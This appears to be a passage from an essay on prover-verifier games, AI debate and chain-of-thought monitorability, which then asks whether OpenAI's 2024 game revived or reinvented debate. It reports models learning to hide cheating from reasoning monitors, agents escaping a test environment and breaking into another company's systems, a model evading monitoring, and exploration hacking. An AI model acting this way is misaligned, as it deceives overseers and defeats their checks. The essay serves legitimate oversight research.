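In the 2024 game, the verifier graded the same text in which the prover solved the problem. Newer reasoning models usually reason at length in a separate chain of thought, or reasoning trace, then write a shorter answer for the user. Developers can read the chain of thought to look for signs that the model is cheating or trying to avoid its restrictions.

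OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which is different from legibility. For example, a model's notes on a programming task might be hard to follow but easy to monitor because they include the remark that the tests check only two cases and that it will simply return those two answers. The sneaky prover's solution that ends in 75 is easy to read line by line, but nothing in it reveals that the model was trying to mislead anyone.

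Training a model to produce readable reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the chain of thought mentions a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and a grader that relies on the chain of thought can't distinguish the two. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they included a monitor's verdict on the reasoning in the reward for programming tasks, the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

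Kirchner and colleagues had warned in 2024 that any pressure on the chain of thought might limit the prover's performance and worsen "deceptive alignment", by which they meant a model hiding its own intent. They cited experiments in which models had tampered with their rewards or retained hidden behaviour after safety training, but did not test whether checkability training had such an effect.

The sneaky role makes the concern more serious because it rewards the prover for writing reasoning that hides a flaw from the reader, and the helpful prover shares the same weights. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning would not want it to have that skill. The prompt sets the role, so the skill may never appear outside the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one dataset, so their results can't show whether the skill carries over to other kinds of task.

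### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The 2024 game would have broken this rule. The proposal followed several security incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

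The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises OpenAI's proposed guidelines, which say automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI presented this as a recommendation for reinforcement learning, not a description of how it had trained every earlier model, and the guidelines don't cover deployment. They also recommend, among other things, cleaning training data, penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, and keeping records that an agent can't alter. None of the measures the article summarises is a debate or a prover–verifier game.

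OpenAI also recommended live monitoring during training by a system that can alert staff and pause a run. A monitor might read text similar to what a grader reads, but only the grader's score changes the model's weights, so that the model learns to write whatever scores well. The monitor's alarm stops the run and leads someone to investigate. The monitor remains useful only if developers don't turn its alarms into a reward, either directly or by repeatedly adjusting training until the alarms stop.

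### Why a translator avoids the conflict

Kirchner and colleagues suggested a separate translator, a design that would comply with OpenAI's later rule. The solver would be rewarded only for its answer, with no constraints on its reasoning, and the verifier would see only the translator's proof.

For the problem about Shawna's father, the solver might write "15? No, that's 3 times 5, wrong one. 9. So 45." The translator would write that Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9 and her father is 5 × 9 = 45. A low score for an unclear proof would train the translator to explain better, but it would not train the solver to tidy its notes or leave out anything that looks bad. Developers could then show the proof to people checking the answer and the notes to a monitor looking for misbehaviour.

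Kim and Lee's version protects the solver especially well because they freeze it before training the translator, so the verifier's scores can't affect the solver's reasoning. If one model did both jobs, training it to write polished proofs might also change how it reasoned, even if no grader saw the reasoning.

Some problems remain. The translator may also reason before it writes, and graders would have to leave that reasoning ungraded too. The translator's sneaky role still teaches a model to write deceptive proofs. And a clear proof can't replace the solver's notes as evidence of what the solver intended, because the translator's job is to justify the answer, not to report how the solver found it.

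Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that it stays readable. When OpenAI rewarded its 2024 prover only for correct answers, the prover's working became largely unintelligible. A solver trained for long enough could start writing notes that a monitor can't interpret. The translator avoids one cause of poor monitorability, a reward for reasoning that looks good, but developers would still have to watch for others.

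### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since reported that its models' reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their behaviour. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and acknowledged in its safety overview that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card describes the decrease as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

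Part of the evidence comes from tests of whether a model can change its reasoning on request. In one, the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is reassuring because a model that fails probably can't disguise its reasoning either. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, noted that it had used a forbidden word and then used it four more times.

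By September the results were very different. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these success rates for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word):

| Model | Reasoning changed as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March figure doesn't belong in this table because it came from longer reasoning, which models find harder to control.

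Astra also sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only used its tools. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would have nothing to examine in those attacks, but one that also watches the model's actions could still notice them.

These tests mostly show what Astra can do when asked, and a model that can avoid a word on request doesn't necessarily hide its plans unprompted. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra could not yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Astra misbehaved less, provided the monitor was equally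 likely to notice misbehaviour by either model. If Astra was better at hiding its intentions, some of the improvement may not be real.

The cause of the change is unclear. The study that The Decoder describes found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made models much worse at controlling their reasoning, so more training of that kind would not by itself explain Astra's score. No public evidence connects the change to checkability training either. Outsiders don't know what Astra's graders could see during training, so they can't use Astra to test OpenAI's new rule.

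The trend continued in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, and thinks OpenAI has no plan to prevent that. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

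Outside researchers will now examine the same question. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months to assess whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

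Legible answers matter more when a model's reasoning reveals less, because a person who can check a solution doesn't have to trust the model's account of its intentions. But the 2024 game dealt with short solutions that a reader could judge as a whole. An agent that spends hours using tools leaves a long record of actions, and its final report may omit a harmful one, so a verifier would have to check the actions as well as the report.

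### Debate at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Debate research has a clearer public record over the same period. The experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate's original purpose more closely than OpenAI's game did, because their rewards came from a weaker judge's verdicts rather than from known answers.

The evidence about Anthropic is older. The experiments Radhakrishnan described date from 2023, so they can't show whether the company still trains models by debate. Leike, a leading supporter of scalable oversight, moved to Anthropic, but he has long worked on several such methods, so his move isn't evidence that the company uses debate in particular.

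### A safety case built on debate

Geoffrey Irving later moved from Google DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has treated debate as a possible basis for showing that a very capable model is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-authored, sets out what a safety argument based on debate would need.

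A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Developers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries already write them. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research and worries that the model might sabotage the work, for instance by inventing results. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

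The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the model gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because the company keeps training the model.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and the company expects no more than 2% of the answers to be wrong. The fourth claim then requires the company to show that about 20 wrong answers could not do serious damage, even if the model chose which 20. This is plausible for research advice that people can test later, but much less so for a model that controls a power station.

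How quickly the company retrains the model matters too. If a single decision can waste at most a day of research, and the company retrains after every 50 decisions, a model that starts to misbehave could waste up to 50 days of work before retraining could correct it. Buhl and colleagues would therefore continue to hold debates about the model's answers and actions after it goes into use, a stage that OpenAI's game lacks.

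Theorem 1 in the 2024 paper roughly corresponds to the second claim. Anyone relying on a prover–verifier game would also have to defend counterparts of the other three claims.

The first claim faces a problem called exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce it. A debater might never use a good objection, to keep people from learning about it. The sneaky prover in OpenAI's game could similarly hold back its most convincing mistakes. The verifier would then look more reliable than it was, and training new attackers from the same starting model might not help, since they could do the same.

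Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out but suggest several approaches. One is to stop training the first debater, Alice, and continue training her opponent, Bob. If Bob soon starts winning, Alice was probably not playing as well as she could. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Another is to take many attempts from a model that the company mostly trusts and use the best one as a minimum for how well the debater should be able to do with more training.

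The second claim depends on human judgements being accurate enough to reward the right answers. If a judge favours long objections, as the model that judged Google DeepMind's debates did, the best strategy is to write them, and perfect play makes the problem worse. Partly for this reason, the safety case covers only conceptual and experimental questions about AI research, where the team expects people to have fewer systematic biases, and leaves out questions that involve value judgements.

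The second claim also depends on solving the obfuscated arguments problem. Buhl and colleagues rely on the method in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which assumes stability. When that assumption fails, the method gives no answer instead of a wrong one. This would not make the model unsafe, but it could make it useless if it happened on too many important questions.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument this way. They hope to combine this kind of argument with other evidence, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave and studies of its internal workings, so that a weakness in one argument would not undermine the whole case.

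## Revival or convergent reinvention

OpenAI's 2024 game is not clearly a revival or a reinvention of debate. OpenAI took the technique from the Toronto group, which had started from the theory of interactive proofs, and applied it to a problem that OpenAI's own researchers had studied since the debate trials. Kirchner and colleagues don't use either label for their work, so both are interpretations. Historians and philosophers of science have proposed several ways to distinguish revival from reinvention, and they don't all lead to the same answer here.

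### When two groups have the same idea

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science contains thousands of "multiples", or similar discoveries that people made independently. The discoveries can be years apart, as long as the later scientist doesn't know about the earlier discovery. Debate and OpenAI's game could therefore count as a multiple despite the six years between them, but only if the researchers who developed the game didn't know about debate.

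Merton thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers focus on the problem. In a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other people made them again.

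Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this idea on more than 40 million journal articles. They treated papers as functionally equivalent if the papers had independently displaced the same older reference. Their results support the claim that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, though the number of discoverers follows a long-tailed distribution instead of the Poisson distribution Merton had assumed.

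Functional equivalence is a useful standard for convergent reinvention, but debate and OpenAI's game don't meet it. A developer needs ground-truth labels to run the game but not to train models by debate. At most, the two groups independently discovered a more general idea, such as the value of training a judge's adviser against an adversary.

### Descent and likeness

The philosopher David Hull argues in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (1988), a summary of his book *Science as a Process*, that scientific ideas form lineages much as organisms do, because scientists pass them on, often with changes. For Hull, an idea belongs to a lineage because of where it came from, regardless of how closely it resembles its ancestors.

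Bradie (1991), in *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages*, points out some strange consequences. Two people with nearly identical theories don't share a theory in this sense unless a chain of influence connects them. If scientists pass on a doctrine with a small change each time, it could eventually become its own negation and still count as the same tradition.

A similar reversal separates debate from OpenAI's game. Debate deliberately assigns no player to fool the judge, while the game gives that role to the sneaky prover. Hull would still place the game in debate's lineage if it descends from debate, but similarity alone would not put it there.

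Bradie suspects that both criteria are useful. A "Darwinian" can be someone whom Darwin influenced, or someone who holds similar views without having heard of him. *Between Hull and a Hard Core* makes a stronger case for likeness, arguing that a research programme needs a cohesive set of tenets to inspire and guide research. Debate's best candidate for such a tenet is the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Nobody refutes anything in OpenAI's game, so on this view the game is hard to count as debate, even if it descends from debate.

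Similarity can also be evidence of descent, but some similarities are stronger evidence than others. *Phylogenetic Analogies in the Conceptual Development of Science* explains the biologist Willi Hennig's principle that features two groups inherited from a distant ancestor don't show that they are close relatives. Humans and lizards both have five digits on each limb, a trait inherited from an ancestor they share with horses. Horses have only one digit on each limb, but humans are more closely related to them than to lizards.

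Debate and OpenAI's game both have a limited judge and a powerful adviser whom the judge can't trust, but so does every interactive proof. Adversaries are also common in machine learning, where researchers have trained one network to fool another since at least 2014, when generative adversarial networks appeared. Kirchner and colleagues note that their method can count as adversarial training of the verifier. These similarities are therefore weak evidence that the game came from debate. A rule peculiar to debate, such as cross-examination or the choice of a single disputed claim, would be much better evidence, but the game has none.

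### Programmes that stall and recover

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that researchers in a research programme protect a core of ideas and adjust other assumptions around it. In his account, the programme progresses while the adjustments lead to successful new predictions, and degenerates when they only explain away failures. A degenerating programme can recover, so its abandonment doesn't prove that its core ideas were wrong.

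Researchers can recover an idea they had no part in developing. Hull notes that an idea can sit unused in a book or journal for generations until somebody happens to find it and starts a new line of work. But to call later work a recovery, a historian has to know what stopped the earlier programme and whether the later researchers overcame it.

### A settled case: neural networks

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published mathematical proofs of what it could not do. The best-known example is exclusive-or, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

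A simple perceptron multiplies the inputs by weights *w₁* and *w₂*, adds the results, and gives 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | *w₁* > *t* |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | *w₂* > *t* |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | *w₁* + *w₂* ≤ *t* |

The two middle conditions imply that *w₁* + *w₂* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, the sum is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work.

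A network with a middle layer can compute the function easily. One middle unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit gives 1 when only the first of these is active. Such a network was hard to train because nobody had a good general method for working out how to change the middle units' weights. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls this a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds back everything around it.

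According to the official history, Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress was impossible and that researchers had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this interpretation owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that was building institutions and gaining legitimacy. Researchers had considerable room to interpret the results differently.

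Neural networks returned in the 1980s with the help of back-propagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The method requires units whose output changes smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who popularised it in 1986, discussed Minsky and Papert's objection and said they had answered it.

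This was a revival by almost any standard. The researchers knew the earlier work, kept its basic mechanism, and overcame the obstacle that had held it back. But few of the original people took part, and Rosenblatt had died in 1971. Several researchers, including Paul Werbos in the 1970s, had also worked out back-propagation independently. Since a revived programme can rely on a technique that was invented several times, there is good reason to trace the two separately in OpenAI's case too.

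### Five tests

These accounts suggest five questions to ask about any apparent revival:

1. **Acknowledged sources:** do the later researchers say that they built on the earlier work?
2. **Shared people:** did anyone work on both, or work closely with people who did?
3. **Same problem:** were both groups trying to solve the same thing?
4. **Same mechanism:** do the methods share features that they are unlikely to have got from elsewhere?
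5. **Answer to the difficulty:** did the later researchers deal with whatever had stopped the earlier work?

A shared problem is the weakest evidence of a revival, because Merton would expect one in a multiple discovery too. Shared people make influence possible but don't prove it, and the return of neural networks shows that a revival can happen without them. The last test, which concerns the old difficulty, is the most demanding. Work can revive a programme before solving that difficulty, but researchers who are knowingly continuing the programme would normally at least discuss the difficulty.

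### What the Toronto group took from debate

If anyone reinvented part of debate, it was probably the Toronto group in 2021 rather than OpenAI in 2024, because the Toronto group designed the basic game. Anil and colleagues say they were inspired by the theory of proofs, including interactive proofs. They worried that neural networks are easy to attack and can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar data, and they wanted to train networks whose answers people or simpler programs could check.

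They also say their game differs from debate in purpose as well as in the number of players. They wanted to use it to discover good ways of proving things, whereas by their account Irving and colleagues expected adversarial debaters to make the system robust.

Anil and colleagues see their work as closer to a debate game that they attribute to "the rationalist community", a loose group of writers and readers centred on the forum LessWrong. They are referring to the 2020 write-up of OpenAI's trials with human debaters, which was posted there. They don't mention that the game came from OpenAI, so they may have known the trials mainly as a forum post.

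Written sources thus connect OpenAI's debate trials to Toronto and back to OpenAI, but the connection is weak. Anil and colleagues compare their aims with those of the debate researchers but don't say they took any rule from them. They thank none of debate's inventors and nobody who ran the OpenAI trials. They also don't cite the report on obfuscated arguments, which had come out eight months earlier.

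### What OpenAI took from Toronto

Kirchner and colleagues are much more explicit about drawing on the Toronto work. They say in their abstract that the Toronto game inspired their algorithm, and they credit Anil and colleagues with first connecting such games to the alignment problem. They base their definitions of completeness and soundness on interactive proofs and on a related theory of how someone with little data can check what another party has learned from a lot of data.

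Anil and colleagues in Toronto wanted future researchers to try harder problems, and suggested that a verifier built to resemble human perception could lead provers to write proofs that people understand. OpenAI partly did both by using word problems and a small model as a stand-in for human readers.

In the 2024 paper, Kirchner and colleagues describe debate as one of several oversight methods that rest on the same hypothesis, and they compare its rules with those of their own game. They cite iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling when explaining why they used small verifiers, arguing that if human feedback on advanced systems is limited, work that weaker models can check may also be easier for people to judge. The idea of a legibility tax comes from an essay that Leike published in 2022.

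In Hull's account of citation, scientists gain support by showing that their work rests on earlier research, but they give up some credit for originality. Kirchner and colleagues gave up credit they could have tried to keep when they named the Toronto game as their inspiration, so the statement is probably sincere. Their citation of the 2018 debate paper is weaker evidence of influence because, as Hull observes, there is little point in leaving out a famous contribution when everyone who matters already knows whose it is.

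The acknowledgements also point to people other than debate's inventors. Besides Jeff Wu and John Schulman, Kirchner and colleagues thank Jenny Nitishinskaya and Boaz Barak for comments on drafts. Wu had worked on the book summaries and the self-critiquing models, and Nitishinskaya on CriticGPT. Barak is a complexity theorist who co-wrote the textbook that Anil and colleagues cite for interactive proofs. These names are consistent with a project that combined OpenAI's work on critiques with ideas from complexity theory, though acknowledgements don't show what anybody contributed.

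The 2024 paper doesn't cite the obfuscated arguments report. Kirchner and colleagues were willing to cite forum posts, since they cite a 2020 post by Evan Hubinger proposing a method of oversight modelled on a prediction market. They also knew about the problem, which Leike had discussed publicly in July 2023. They may have considered the report irrelevant to short solutions with known answers. That would be reasonable, but it also suggests that they weren't trying to complete the debate researchers' unfinished work.

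| Test | Neural networks in the 1980s and the perceptron | OpenAI's game and debate | OpenAI's game and the Toronto game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged sources | Yes | Cited, but not as the inspiration | Yes, as the inspiration |
| Shared people | Few | No shared authors, but close colleagues | None among the authors |
| Same problem | Yes | Largely, but OpenAI had labels | Largely |
| Same mechanism | Yes, with more layers | Only in general features | Yes, with an added sneaky role |
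| Answer to the difficulty | Yes | No | Partly, by moving to harder problems |

### The case for revival

One argument for the revival interpretation is that the people involved had earlier ties to debate. Leike and Wu had written papers with Christiano, one of debate's inventors, and with Long Ouyang, who worked on the debate trials. Leike and McAleese had also helped with Anthropic's debate experiments in 2023. That year, Leike said that OpenAI planned to continue with a group of methods that included debate.

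OpenAI also had the same purpose as debate's inventors, and Kirchner and colleagues proposed future versions that would be closer to debate. If Hull is right that a lineage can change greatly over time, it shouldn't matter that the judge hears only one side in the 2024 version. On this view, debate led to critique models and then to the game, with the rules changing at each step while the problem stayed the same.

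The strongest evidence against calling this a revival of debate is that Kirchner and colleagues neither solve the obfuscated arguments problem nor mention it. Their labels let them avoid it during training. When neural networks returned, by contrast, their supporters named the old obstacle and explained how they had overcome it. Leike and Christiano both doubted that the obfuscated arguments problem mattered much in practice yet, so a revival might reasonably begin elsewhere. But the case for a revival would then depend mainly on the researchers being colleagues with a shared purpose, and by that standard almost any OpenAI project on oversight would count as a revival of debate.

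### The case for convergent reinvention

The conditions Merton describes were all present in 2021. Interactive proofs had existed since the 1980s, researchers knew how to train networks against each other, and many were worried about trusting the results. Someone who combined these could easily arrive at a prover and a verifier without drawing on debate. The Toronto group describe their own work this way, and their game has one prover, no exchange of arguments and no human judge.

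OpenAI then adopted the Toronto game, including its leader and follower and its definitions of success. OpenAI's move from yes-or-no questions to problems that all have a correct answer left a gap that the sneaky prover fills, so its addition can be explained without reference to debate. The Toronto group could plausibly have designed the same game without ever reading about debate, and OpenAI could have adapted it in the same way.

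The strongest evidence against this interpretation is the overlap in people. Leike had worked on scalable oversight for years, and he and McAleese knew recent debate experiments well enough to help with them. Merton requires inventors to be unaware of related work, and these two can't have been when they reached their method. The Toronto group also knew about debate, at least by the time they wrote their paper.

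Knowing about a method is different from building on it, and the Toronto group might have read the debate papers only after designing their game, when they were looking for related work. The published record doesn't show whether they did. It rules out multiple discovery in the strict sense at OpenAI but leaves open a looser kind of convergence in Toronto.

### The case for a separate branch

A third possibility is that debate and the prover–verifier game each drew separately on the theory of interactive proofs. The Toronto group used it to develop the prover–verifier game, while debate's inventors used it to work out how much a judge could learn from two competing players. OpenAI then brought the Toronto group's work into its own oversight programme, which supplied the purpose, the language models and the trials with human judges.

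This explains why the methods look related although Kirchner and colleagues name only one of them as their inspiration. Both methods could have inherited a limited judge and an untrusted adviser from interactive proofs, so by Hennig's principle these shared features don't show that either method came from the other. Hammond and Adam-Day's broad definition of prover–verifier games covers both methods and is also consistent with this explanation, though it classifies games by their rules rather than their history.

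Hull thought that lines of ideas rarely merge unless the scientific communities behind them merge too. OpenAI's game seems to be an exception. No Toronto author worked on it, and the idea appears to have reached OpenAI through published work. Leike, McAleese and the colleagues they thanked did provide continuity on the oversight side of the project.

The biggest problem for this interpretation is the source that Irving and colleagues acknowledge for debate. They report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, and they present complexity classes as an analogy. They clearly used complexity theory to analyse debate, but that doesn't establish that debate came from it. If debate came from amplification, then debate and prover–verifier games don't share the ancestor that this interpretation gives them.

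A more modest version avoids the problem. In this version, only the technique came from interactive proofs, by way of Toronto, while the reason for using it came from OpenAI's work on oversight, of which debate had been an important part. This fits the documents best because it accounts for the named inspiration and the shared people, without assuming that the missing discussion of obfuscated arguments was an accidental omission. It would have to change if notes or interviews showed that the OpenAI team had started from debate and found the Toronto paper later.

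### Whether debate was vindicated

Whether OpenAI revived debate or arrived at a similar method independently doesn't change what its 2024 results support. They give some support to the claim that training against an adversary can help a weak judge, on easy problems with known answers. They don't test whether an opponent's objections help the judge, or whether the method works without labels. Even if OpenAI had revived debate, the results wouldn't prove that the company was wrong to stop working on it in 2020, and debate's supporters would still need evidence on both points.

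If the Toronto group arrived at an adversarial game independently, the resemblance is a modest sign that the problem leads people towards such games. If they borrowed the idea, it shows only that one earlier proposal was influential. Even independent invention wouldn't prove that the idea works, since several groups can make the same mistake separately.

Whether the 2024 work is a revival or a reinvention also affects which lessons the later researchers are likely to have carried over. People who knowingly continue a programme tend to inherit its list of known failures, while those who come to a similar method from elsewhere may have to rediscover them. For example, a team that moves the 2024 game to long solutions without labels could run into obfuscated arguments and not recognise them.

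The perceptron controversy shows the risk of judging such matters in hindsight. Olazaran found that its official history changed after neural networks returned. But Minsky and Papert's proofs are still correct for the simple perceptron. The success of larger networks didn't refute them, because researchers had changed the network so that the proofs no longer applied.

By the same standard, prover–estimator debate has a better claim than OpenAI's game to have rescued the original idea, because it keeps two competing players and changes the rules to deal with obfuscated arguments. The rescue is incomplete, since it covers only stable arguments. "Revival" is also not quite the right word, because research on debate had continued outside OpenAI.
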